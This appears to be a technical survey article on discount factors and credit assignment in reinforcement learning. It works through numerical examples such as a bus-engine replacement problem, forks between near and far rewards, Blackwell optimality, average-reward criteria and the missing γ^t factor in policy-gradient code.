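# Credit assignment and discounting in reinforcement learning, and the strategies that learning agents converge to

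## Discounting, credit assignment and the learning rules behind them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. These rewards often arrive late. A chess program gets its result only at the end of the game, perhaps forty moves after the mistake that lost it. The designer must therefore decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, for each step of delay. The program also needs a way to work out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward, which is called credit assignment.

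Discounting and credit assignment are both older than the field of reinforcement learning. In 1937, the economist Paul Samuelson used a discount factor to describe people's preference for sooner rewards. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961, asking how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis dealt with credit assignment over time, and in 1989 Chris Watkins combined this work with the mathematics of optimal control in an algorithm called Q-learning.

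### An agent and its return

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to work by hand, in which a manager looks after a bus engine. The manager is the agent, and everything outside the agent is its environment. The state is the engine's mileage, which is either low or high. In each period the manager chooses an action, either keeping the engine or replacing it. The reward is the period's profit, which is 1 for keeping a low-mileage engine, 0.2 for keeping a high-mileage one and −0.5 for a replacement. If the manager keeps a low-mileage engine, it has a 50% chance of reaching high mileage by the next period. A high-mileage engine stays that way until the manager replaces it, and a replacement always returns the mileage to low. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The problem is a Markov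 decision process because the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards with each weighted by the discount factor γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the manager keeps the engine for two periods, replaces it in the third and keeps the new one in the fourth, after which the company sells the bus. The rewards are 1, 1, −0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 − 0.405 + 0.729 = 2.224, and with γ = 0.5 it is 1.5. With γ = 1 the return is the sum of the rewards, 2.5. With γ = 0 it is the first reward, 1, so an agent trained with γ = 0 is myopic.

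A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). This number, called the effective horizon, is a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead rewards still contribute much to the return.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps' delay | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
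| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A reward at the horizon keeps a little over a third of its weight, and the rewards beyond it still add up. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for how many steps an agent must count before it can safely ignore the rest. If no reward is larger than 1 and the error may be at most 0.01, the formula gives 66 steps for γ = 0.9, 917 for γ = 0.99 and 11,508 for γ = 0.999.

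### What the discount factor stands for

In economics, γ describes a person's preference between earlier and later rewards. A person with γ = 0.9 per year is indifferent between 90 dollars now and 100 dollars in a year, which implies an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, or about 11%. Economists try to estimate γ from people's choices. As Rawat recounts, Tjalling Koopmans derived the exponential form in 1960 from a few axioms, including that preferences depend on the delay between rewards and not on the calendar date. People's choices do not fit this form very well. Someone may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 366 days to 100 in 365. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) connects such reversals with a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Exponential discounting never produces these reversals, because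 a day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever it comes.

The discount factor γ can also describe the risk that the process ends. If the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the agent does, the expected sum of undiscounted rewards equals the discounted return. This is because a reward with a delay of k steps arrives only if the process survives k times, which has probability γᵏ. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves like one that faces a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, and its effective horizon is its expected lifetime. Dewanto and Gallagher criticize this interpretation because it assumes the same risk in every state and after every action, while a real robot is more likely to break down if it drives off a ledge.

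Very often, though, designers use γ for mathematical convenience rather than to represent anything in the world. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, and two infinite sums are hard to compare. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. It also makes the estimates converge, because each full round of updates to the agent's predictions multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 but may take 2,302 at γ = 0.999. A smaller γ also makes estimates vary less from one run to the next, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which chance has had the most time to disturb. But it introduces bias, since those distant rewards may matter. If every run has a natural end, the sum is finite anyway and designers can do without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that γ =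 1 is the common choice in training language models, whose responses all have finite length.

Dewanto and Gallagher treat γ as part of the task when it describes a preference or a risk. When it only keeps the sums of rewards finite and the estimates steady, they consider it part of the method and call it an artificial discount factor.

### Value and the temporal-difference error

An agent knows the return only after it has acted, so it needs a prediction of the return to choose its actions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage of the action, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

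The values of successive states are related, because a return is one reward plus γ times the return from the next step. With γ = 0.9, the manager's best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one. Under this policy, the low-mileage state has a value of 5.34 and the high-mileage state has a value of 4.31. Replacing a high-mileage engine costs 0.5 and leads to the low-mileage state, so its value is −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31. Keeping the engine for one more period has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, so its advantage is −0.23.

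A manager who knew all the probabilities could solve these equations directly. A learner does not know them and has to start from guesses. What it can check, after every step, is whether its guesses agree with one another. The temporal-difference (TD) error makes that check:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present state, r the reward and s′ the next state. In this example, the guessed values are 5 for low mileage and 4 for high. If the manager keeps a low-mileage engine, earns 1 and finds the mileage still low, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5, so the period went better than the guess implied. If the mileage turns high instead, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −0.4.

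Psychologists had already found something similar in animals. In a 1969 experiment that Rawat describes, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then added a light to the noise. The rats did not learn to fear the light because the noise already predicted the shock, leaving no error to learn from. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 formula for this kind of learning is the TD rule with γ = 0.

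### Two answers to the credit assignment problem

In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect half a dozen later wordings of Minsky's question and find that they agree informally on what credit is, but not on how to define it mathematically. Credit is hard to assign because feedback comes late, is noisy and contains little information about its cause, so a lucky result looks much like a deserved one. In their smallest example, the agent makes several moves, but only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. A learner that credits every move on a successful path will credit moves that made no difference, and only many runs with varied moves can correct that.

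The simplest method is to wait. A Monte Carlo learner plays to the end, adds up the actual return and moves its estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the learner updates one estimate from another without waiting for the full return. The learner changes V(s) by α times the TD error. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already used bootstrapping, adjusting its score for one position towards its score for the next.

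The two methods can move the same estimate in opposite directions after the same experience. In the four periods that ended in the sale of the bus, with guesses of 5 and 4 and α = 0.1, the return was 2.224, so the Monte Carlo learner lowers its estimate for the first low-mileage state from 5 to 4.72. The bootstrapping learner uses only the first period, finds an error of +0.5 and raises the estimate to 5.05. If the guesses stay fixed during the run, the four TD errors are 0.5, −0.4, 0 and −4, the last of which comes from the sale. Multiplied by γ once for each step of delay, they add up to 0.5 − 0.36 + 0 − 2.916 = −2.776, which equals the Monte Carlo error, 2.224 − 5.

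The total prediction error is the same under both methods, but they assign it to different states. Monte Carlo adjusts the estimates of all earlier states in response to the sale at once. Bootstrapping first adjusts only the estimate at the step where the sale happened, and the lower estimate reaches earlier states over later runs. This delay helps if the sale was a fluke, but if the first decision caused it, the learner will be slow to find out. In general, a full return is right on average but includes the randomness of every later step, while a bootstrapped target includes the randomness of one step and any error in the next estimate. Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states, let a designer choose a point between the two.

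### Q-learning and the policy gradient

These rules predict returns but do not yet choose actions. Q-learning does both, with a table of estimates Q(s, a) and a bootstrapped update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the manager values replacing a high-mileage engine at 3. In the low-mileage state, the manager values keeping the engine at 5 and replacing it at 4. After one replacement with a reward of −0.5, and with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 3 + 0.1 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 3) = 3.1.

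Because of the maximum, the agent learns about the best policy even while it follows another one. It has to try other actions sometimes, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover that a different one is better. Usually, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε. In a fixed environment, Q-learning with a table of estimates provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

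A policy gradient method skips the table and adjusts the policy itself. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each run the learner changes them so that actions with a high return become more likely:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more probable. Suppose a single number θ sets the probability of replacing a high-mileage engine at 1/(1+e^−θ), which is one half when θ = 0. The direction for a replacement is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the engine is replaced, the return is 4 and α = 0.1, then θ becomes 0 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of replacing rises to 0.55.

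This method is called REINFORCE, and the example shows one of its weaknesses: any positive return makes the action more likely, even a below-average one. If the average return in that state is 4.2, the replacement did slightly worse than usual. Using the estimated advantage of −0.2 instead of the return moves θ to −0.01 and lowers the probability to 0.4975. Yang and colleagues explain that the raw return is an unbiased but very noisy signal, and that actor–critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function, the critic, and subtracting its prediction from the return.

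### What is optimal, and what the agent learns

The discount factor is part of the definition of the return, so changing it can change which policy is optimal. The learning rate α, the exploration rate ε and the choice between Monte Carlo and bootstrapping are not, so they don't change the optimal policy for a single agent in a fixed environment. They affect how quickly and steadily the agent learns, and how close it gets to that policy with the experience it has.

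Solving the same equations for other values of γ shows that, in the engine problem, replacing a high-mileage engine is worthwhile only if γ is above 14/23, or about 0.61. At γ = 0.5, keeping the old engine forever is worth 0.40 and replacing it is worth at most 0.23. Yet over the long run, replacing earns an average of 0.5 per period, while never replacing eventually earns 0.2. Whether never replacing is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. An owner who is that impatient, or who expects to lose the bus at any moment, should never replace the engine. But if an engineer picked 0.5 to make the estimates settle faster, never replacing is the wrong policy, even though the agent has correctly learned the best policy for that γ.

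Above 0.61, raising γ changes no decision. Going from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, lifts the value of a low-mileage engine from 5.3 to 50.3 and slows learning, but the best policy stays the same. Every finite problem has such a threshold. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. But nobody knows the threshold in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning with a range of discount factors and found that it converged more slowly when γ was high and reached worse final policies when γ was low.

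When experience is limited, a designer who cares about rewards 100 steps away may still do better by training the agent with a shorter horizon, because a small sample gives little information about what happens that far ahead. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages the estimates from fitting noise. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution over the states, and how quickly the influence of the starting state faded. Used this way, γ is a learning setting like α, although changing it can still change which policy is optimal.

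We need to find out whether each setting changes what is optimal or only what an agent learns from limited experience. With one agent, this question usually has an answer, though for γ it depends on the problem.

### When the environment is learning too

With several agents the word "optimal" needs more care. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

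| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defection is the best response to a cooperator, earning 5 instead of 3, and to a defector, earning 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The only one here is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, while mutual cooperation would have earned each 3. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does, is a social dilemma. If the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting now can lose a player the other's cooperation later, and γ determines how much that loss counts against the 2 extra points earned now.

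As long as one player keeps to a fixed policy, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process and everything above applies. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this fails when both players learn at once. If the other player's chance of cooperating drops from 75% to 25%, the expected payoff of defecting falls from 4 to 2, although the rules of the game have not changed. Estimates from earlier rounds are then out of date, and the proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

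In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player's best response is the same whatever the other player does, but in the stag hunt it depends on the other player. Two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 1, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Stag is therefore the best response only if the other hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, since a hunter who switches alone gets less. Which equilibrium two learners reach can depend on how they learn. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners tend towards hare, which is safer but pays less than both hunting stag. Exploration can therefore help determine which equilibrium the agents reach, whereas for a lone agent it affects only the path to the optimum.

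## How the discount factor decides between a near small reward and a far large one

In the engine problem, the best policy changed when γ passed 0.61. A simpler choice shows where such thresholds come from. An agent stands at a fork. Turning left brings a reward of 1 after one step. Turning right brings a reward of 10 after twenty steps, with nothing on the way. Either reward ends the run. The first reward in a return has a weight of 1 and the twentieth has a weight of γ¹⁹, so the agent should turn right only if

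10γ¹⁹ > 1

which means that γ must be above about 0.886. Seen from the fork, the distant 10 is worth 0.46 at γ = 0.85, 1.35 at γ = 0.9 and 3.77 at γ = 0.95.

At the threshold, the effective horizon is less than nine steps, although the far reward is twenty steps away. A reward beyond the horizon can still affect the choice if it is large enough to make up for its small weight. If the far reward is k times as large as the near one and comes n steps later, the threshold is k^(−1/n). Raising the far reward from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.785, and moving the 10 from step 20 to step 200 raises it to 0.988.

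The threshold also depends on what happens after the reward. Suppose the agent returns to the fork after each reward. Always turning left gives a reward of 1 at every step, while always turning right gives 10 every twenty steps, which is half as much per step on average. Left is then the better choice at every γ below 1.

### When more patience means never finishing

In another environment, the agent can take a reward of 5 that ends the run, or it can circle in a loop that pays 0.1 at every step forever. The loop is worth 0.1/(1−γ), which rises with γ from 2 at γ = 0.95 to 10 at γ = 0.99. It equals 5 at γ = 0.98, and above that value the best policy is to circle forever. This policy is optimal for the rewards the agent was given, though a designer who meant the 0.1 to encourage progress toward the 5 will see it as a failure.

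If the reward for finishing is 10 and lies twenty steps away, γ can be either too low or too high for the agent to prefer finishing over circling for 0.1 per step. Finishing is better only when 10γ¹⁹ exceeds 0.1/(1−γ), which holds for γ between about 0.876 and 0.987. Below that range, the agent discounts the final reward too heavily to pursue it, and above it, the endless small rewards add up to more.

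*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example without a loop. The left branch of a fork pays 10 at once, and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72. As γ rises, the agent goes left, then right, then left again, because a moderately patient agent counts the 50 but discounts the later loss more heavily.

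### Blackwell optimality

There is no general limit on how often the best policy can switch as the discount factor γ changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, proved that for any even number of points between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only two policies in which the best policy switches at exactly those points. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other leads through a chain of rewards. The chain's value is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that it crosses 1 at the given points.

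Blackwell proved, however, that in any one finite problem the optimal policy stops switching at some γ below 1. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies can tie at only finitely many values of γ unless they tie everywhere. Above the last tie, the ranking stays fixed. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. In the examples above, the Blackwell-optimal choices are to turn right at the first fork, circle in the loop, and turn left in the example with the loss of 50.

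This suggests that designers who have no natural γ can pick a high enough value and solve the discounted problem. The value must be high enough that every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, because a Blackwell-optimal policy may tie with one that is not. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The action worth 1 is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at exactly 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so an algorithm run at that γ may return it, although it is worse at every higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which all optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 in this example.

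They also derived a formula for a γ that is always high enough, given the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. Any γ above 0.61 would do for the two-state engine problem, but the formula gives 1 − γ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³. That means a horizon of more than 10²² periods, which no agent that learns from experience could use.

### Average reward and the case against discounting

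The alternative is to drop γ and rank policies by their average reward per step over the long run. By this measure, replacing old engines always beats never replacing them, so the engine problem has no threshold. A learner can pursue this goal by subtracting a running estimate r̄ of the average from each reward:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

The values now measure how much better or worse than average things will go from each state. Under the best engine policy, a low-mileage engine is worth exactly 1 more than a high-mileage one.

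Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward, but a policy with the highest average isn't always Blackwell-optimal, because rewards over a finite number of steps don't affect the average. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps can still have the best possible average. At the first fork, where the run ends after one reward, both routes have a long-run average of zero, so this criterion can't be used to choose between them.

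Average reward therefore suits continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong approach to these tasks once the agent uses function approximation. In function approximation, a formula with a limited number of parameters, usually a neural network, replaces the table of values or action probabilities.

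An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value in every state at once. Such a policy always exists when the agent uses a table, but a network may be unable to represent it. The agent then needs the best policy among those the network can represent. Suppose there are two, one with values of 10 and 2 in two states and the other with values of 6 and 7. Neither is better in both states, so the definition doesn't determine which is best.

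Policies could be ranked by a weighted average of their values over the states, but the weights have to be chosen. Weighting states by how often the agent starts in them gives too much importance to the beginning of a task that never ends. Weighting them by how much time the agent spends in each makes γ irrelevant to the ranking. The mileage is low two thirds of the time under the best engine policy, so at γ = 0.9 the weighted value is ⅔ × 5.34 + ⅓ × 4.31 = 5, which is the average reward of 0.5 divided by 1 − γ. The same relation holds for every policy and every γ, so ranking policies this way is the same as ranking them by average reward.

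Ordinary algorithms don't maximize this weighted value. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state, so γ still matters. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between +1 at once and +2 after five steps. If both routes return to the fork after five steps, the +2 route earns twice as much in the long run, yet an agent with γ below about 0.84 takes the +1. Raising γ enough would fix this, but nobody knows in advance how high it must be, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

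One reply is that a weighted average over starting states is a valid objective. It is the right one if γ represents a real risk of the task ending or a real preference for earlier rewards, counted from the start. Naik and colleagues dispute only that this objective suits a never-ending task, not that it can be defined, so their title is stronger than their argument supports. Their argument is strongest when γ is what Dewanto and Gallagher call an artificial discount factor.

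*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that any finite set of policies contains a Blackwell-optimal one, even if the set leaves out the best policy overall. But the paper's language-model tasks have a maximum length and its objective averages over starting states, so the result doesn't answer the objection about continuing tasks.

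Subtracting the average reward from every reward while keeping γ, as *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes, partly remedies the instability. In the engine problem at γ = 0.99, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 49.33 and keeping it one more period is worth 49.04, so a network must detect a small difference between two large numbers. Centring changes the values to −0.67 and −0.96, which still differ by 0.29. It also keeps the value of a low-mileage engine near 0.34 when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, instead of letting it rise almost tenfold.

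Average reward has difficulties of its own. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a tiny change in the policy can make it jump, which is bad for methods that improve a policy in small steps. An agent that circles in the 0.1 loop forever has an average of 0.1, but if it has even a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving for the exit, its long-run average is 0. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that there are still few deep learning algorithms for this objective, and that researchers usually train with a discount but judge the result by total or average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also follows this practice, because a γ close enough to 1 gives the same best policy. For continuing tasks, then, average reward describes the goal more clearly, and discounting is still useful for approximating it.

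### Why a lower discount factor can give better behaviour

When data are scarce, planning with a γ below the designer's true preference can improve the policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They fixed the true γ at 0.99 and generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each ten random actions long. From each data set they estimated the rewards and transition probabilities, computed the best policy for that estimate at several values of γ, and scored each policy in the real problem with γ at 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65.

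They explain this as overfitting. At γ = 0 the transition probabilities don't matter, so only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and with ten states and two actions their number reaches at least 256 out of 1,024. With more candidates, errors in the estimated probabilities are more likely to make a bad policy look best. Their bound on the loss therefore has one term that shrinks as γ approaches the true value and another that grows with γ but shrinks as data accumulate.

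Designers can't determine the best γ from this bound, but Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation works fairly well. They held out part of the data, used the rest to plan at several values of γ, and compared the resulting policies on a model built from the held-out data. The results came close to those of the best fixed γ at every sample size.

Amit and colleagues worked out the exact penalty behind the regularizing effect. If the true discount factor is γₑ, running TD learning with a lower γ is the same as running it with γₑ, after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty of

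(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

for each visited state. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate, which pulls large estimates towards zero. In 4×4 grid problems, a standard penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well. They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 random seeds per setting, and scored them by undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps a γ of around 0.99 was best, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better.

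Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, showed that lowering γ gives the same best policy as keeping γ and mixing every estimated transition with one fixed distribution over next states. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like assuming that, one time in eleven, the next state doesn't depend on the current state or action. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, compare this to a statistical prior, a belief held before seeing the data. A sensible prior loses influence as data accumulate, but this one keeps its one-in-eleven share. For an action tried ten times it counts as much as one imaginary observation, and for an action tried 1,000 times it counts as much as 100. So when some actions have been tried far more than others, a lower γ gives the most correction to the estimates that need it least.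 Amit and colleagues found the same weakness in their penalty, which has little effect on rarely visited states.

For agents that learn from a fixed data set, *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a lower γ also makes the agent more pessimistic, because it is equivalent to optimizing for the worst of the plausible models. Lowering γ improved results even when data was plentiful, but additional pessimism was necessary when data was scarce or patchy.

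Samiei and colleagues found that lowering γ also helped after long training. Their agent collected 40 rewards in a grid, and its score was the undiscounted total, so γ = 1 matched the goal exactly. After 9,900 training episodes, the best γ was 0.938 when the rewards lay in two tight clusters and 0.969 when they were more spread out. Higher values did better when there were fewer rewards. However, according to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), lowering γ is not feasible in tasks where the agent must reach a distant goal and gets hardly any reward before it. A short horizon removes the only signal in such tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained an agent to adjust a search algorithm's settings as it ran, similarly found that larger discount factors covered the long horizon but made learning less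 stable.

### Preference reversal and mixtures of discount factors

Hyperbolic discounting can produce preference reversals, which exponential discounting rules out. For example, suppose a reward's weight is 1/(1 + delay), and an agent chooses between a reward of 1 after d steps and a reward of 3 after d + 10 steps.

| | Value of the 1 | Value of the 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1 | 3/11 = 0.27 | take the 1 |
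| d = 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 3/31 = 0.097 | wait for the 3 |

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 after d steps or wait ten more steps for a reward of 3. A hyperbolic discounter that divides each reward by 1 plus its delay plans to wait when d = 20. The two values are equal at d = 4, and once the smaller reward is closer than that, the agent switches to it. An exponential discounter compares 1 with 3γ¹⁰ at every d, so its choice doesn't change as the rewards get closer. It waits if γ is above about 0.896 and otherwise takes the smaller reward.

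TD learning relies on the same γ applying at every step, so it can't use a hyperbolic weight directly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by Fedus and colleagues, builds the hyperbola from exponentials instead. The average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), so an agent can learn several value functions at once, each with its own γ and an ordinary TD update, and add them up with fixed weights. Even ten values of γ (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95) are enough to reproduce the reversal. When the 1 is available immediately, averaging over these ten gives the delayed 3 a value of only 0.26, so the agent prefers the 1. At d = 20, the 1 is worth 0.040 and the 3 is worth 0.067, so it prefers the 3.

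The same average describes an agent that doesn't know its chance of surviving each step and considers every value equally likely. But such an agent should learn from its own survival. After twenty safe steps, high survival rates are more plausible, and waiting ten more steps for the 3 is worth 3 × 21/31, or about 2, compared with 1 now, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reversal appears only if the agent starts again from the original curve at every step. Naik and colleagues add that hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so they work only for tasks that end.

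Hyperbolic discounting may be useful to a designer when the purpose is to predict people, for example in a program that sends reminders to help someone reach a goal. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) observe in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that researchers still model people in such programs with exponential discounting because the mathematics is easier.

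A mixture of discount factors can also spare the designer from choosing one. Samiei and colleagues let a small network learn the weights for each state, and tested the agent on three tasks in succession. It collected 36 to 40 of the 40 available points in each task, about as many as with the best single γ. But in the last task, five of the ten runs gave most weight to values of γ that did poorly on their own. *AdaGamma* (2026), which instead adjusts γ to the state, notes that most deep reinforcement learning methods still use one fixed value.

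### The missing factor in policy gradient code

Everything so far assumes that an agent with a given γ is trained to maximize the return with that γ. For many policy gradient programs this is not quite true. The discounted return counts from the start of the run, so a decision at step t affects only rewards that have already lost weight. The correct update for that decision is

θ ← θ + α γᵗ G ∇ln π(a|s)

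where G is the return from step t onwards. The REINFORCE update in the previous section has no γᵗ, and neither does most code. Programmers have a practical reason to leave it out. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of 0.007, and the agent would learn almost nothing about the later part of a run.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened update, which omits the factor γᵗ, is in general not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes two decisions. It continues with probability p at the first, and if it does, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q at the second. The discounted return is γpq. The shortened update weights the first decision by γ and the second by 1. No fixed objective has the resulting slopes, because an objective's changes must sum to zero around any closed path through the possible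 policies, and the changes given by these slopes don't.

In this example the mismatch is harmless, because for any γ above 0 both probabilities still rise towards 1. It does harm in another of their examples, where the agent makes the same choice in every state, as may happen when a network can't tell states apart. Always choosing A brings rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing B brings −1, 2 and −100. A is better both in total and for an agent with γ = 0, which should count only the first reward. But without γᵗ, the γ = 0 update adds up the effects of the choice on immediate reward in all states. Choosing A instead of B gains 2 in the first state and loses 4 in the second, so the agent learns to choose B, the worst policy by either standard. Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in longer tasks.

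They also checked eight popular algorithms in a widely used code library. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it. In an October 2026 revision, they limited their proof to the plain update summed over a run under the current policy. Even that update is a true gradient in some tasks, such as those with a single step. The proof doesn't show what more elaborate algorithms maximize, including PPO, which improves a temporary objective built from each batch of data.

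Other researchers are less worried. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that if the real goal is the undiscounted total, the missing factor is 1 anyway. The γ in the critic then only trades bias against noise and makes the values easier for a network to represent. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) supports this reading by proving that the gap between the update without the factor and the undiscounted gradient is at most proportional to 1 − γ. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) gives versions that keep the factor but says that dropping it need not cause significant errors. The common defence that dropping the factor approximates an average-reward setting, made in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), goes too far. Nota and Thomas reply that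 the analysis behind it holds only under certain conditions in continuing tasks, and not for runs that end.

The methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. But an agent trained with γ = 0.99 may not maximize the return at 0.99, or trade near rewards against far ones at that rate. The formula in a paper, the updates and the reported score can each correspond to a different objective, and the updates may correspond to none. A more direct way to measure a trained agent's patience is to put it at a fork like the one above and vary the delay until its choice changes.

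## How multi-step returns and eligibility traces spread credit along a corridor

Ten cells lie in a row. An agent enters at the left, moves one cell to the right at every step, and gets a reward of 1 only when it leaves the last cell. With γ = 0.9, the last cell has a true value of 1 and a cell k steps before it has a value of 0.9ᵏ, so the first cell has a value of about 0.39. The discount factor determines these values, but how quickly the agent learns them depends on how it assigns credit for the reward.

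Suppose all estimates start at zero and the learning rate α is 0.1. In the first run, a one-step TD learner finds an error of 0 in each of the first nine cells, because the next cell's estimate is also 0, and only the last cell's estimate rises, to 0.1. In the second run, the cell before it has an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its estimate rises to 0.009. The effect of the reward moves back one cell per run, and the estimate at the entrance takes 97 runs to reach half its true value. With a Monte Carlo learner, which moves every estimate towards the full return, it takes 7 runs.

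### Multi-step returns

Between these two methods lies the n-step return, which adds up n observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The n-step return is the one-step target when n = 1, and the full return when n reaches past the end of the run. In the corridor, a learner with n = 3 changes the values of the last three cells after the first run, by 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, counting back from the end.

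The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them:

G^λ = (1−λ)(G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …)

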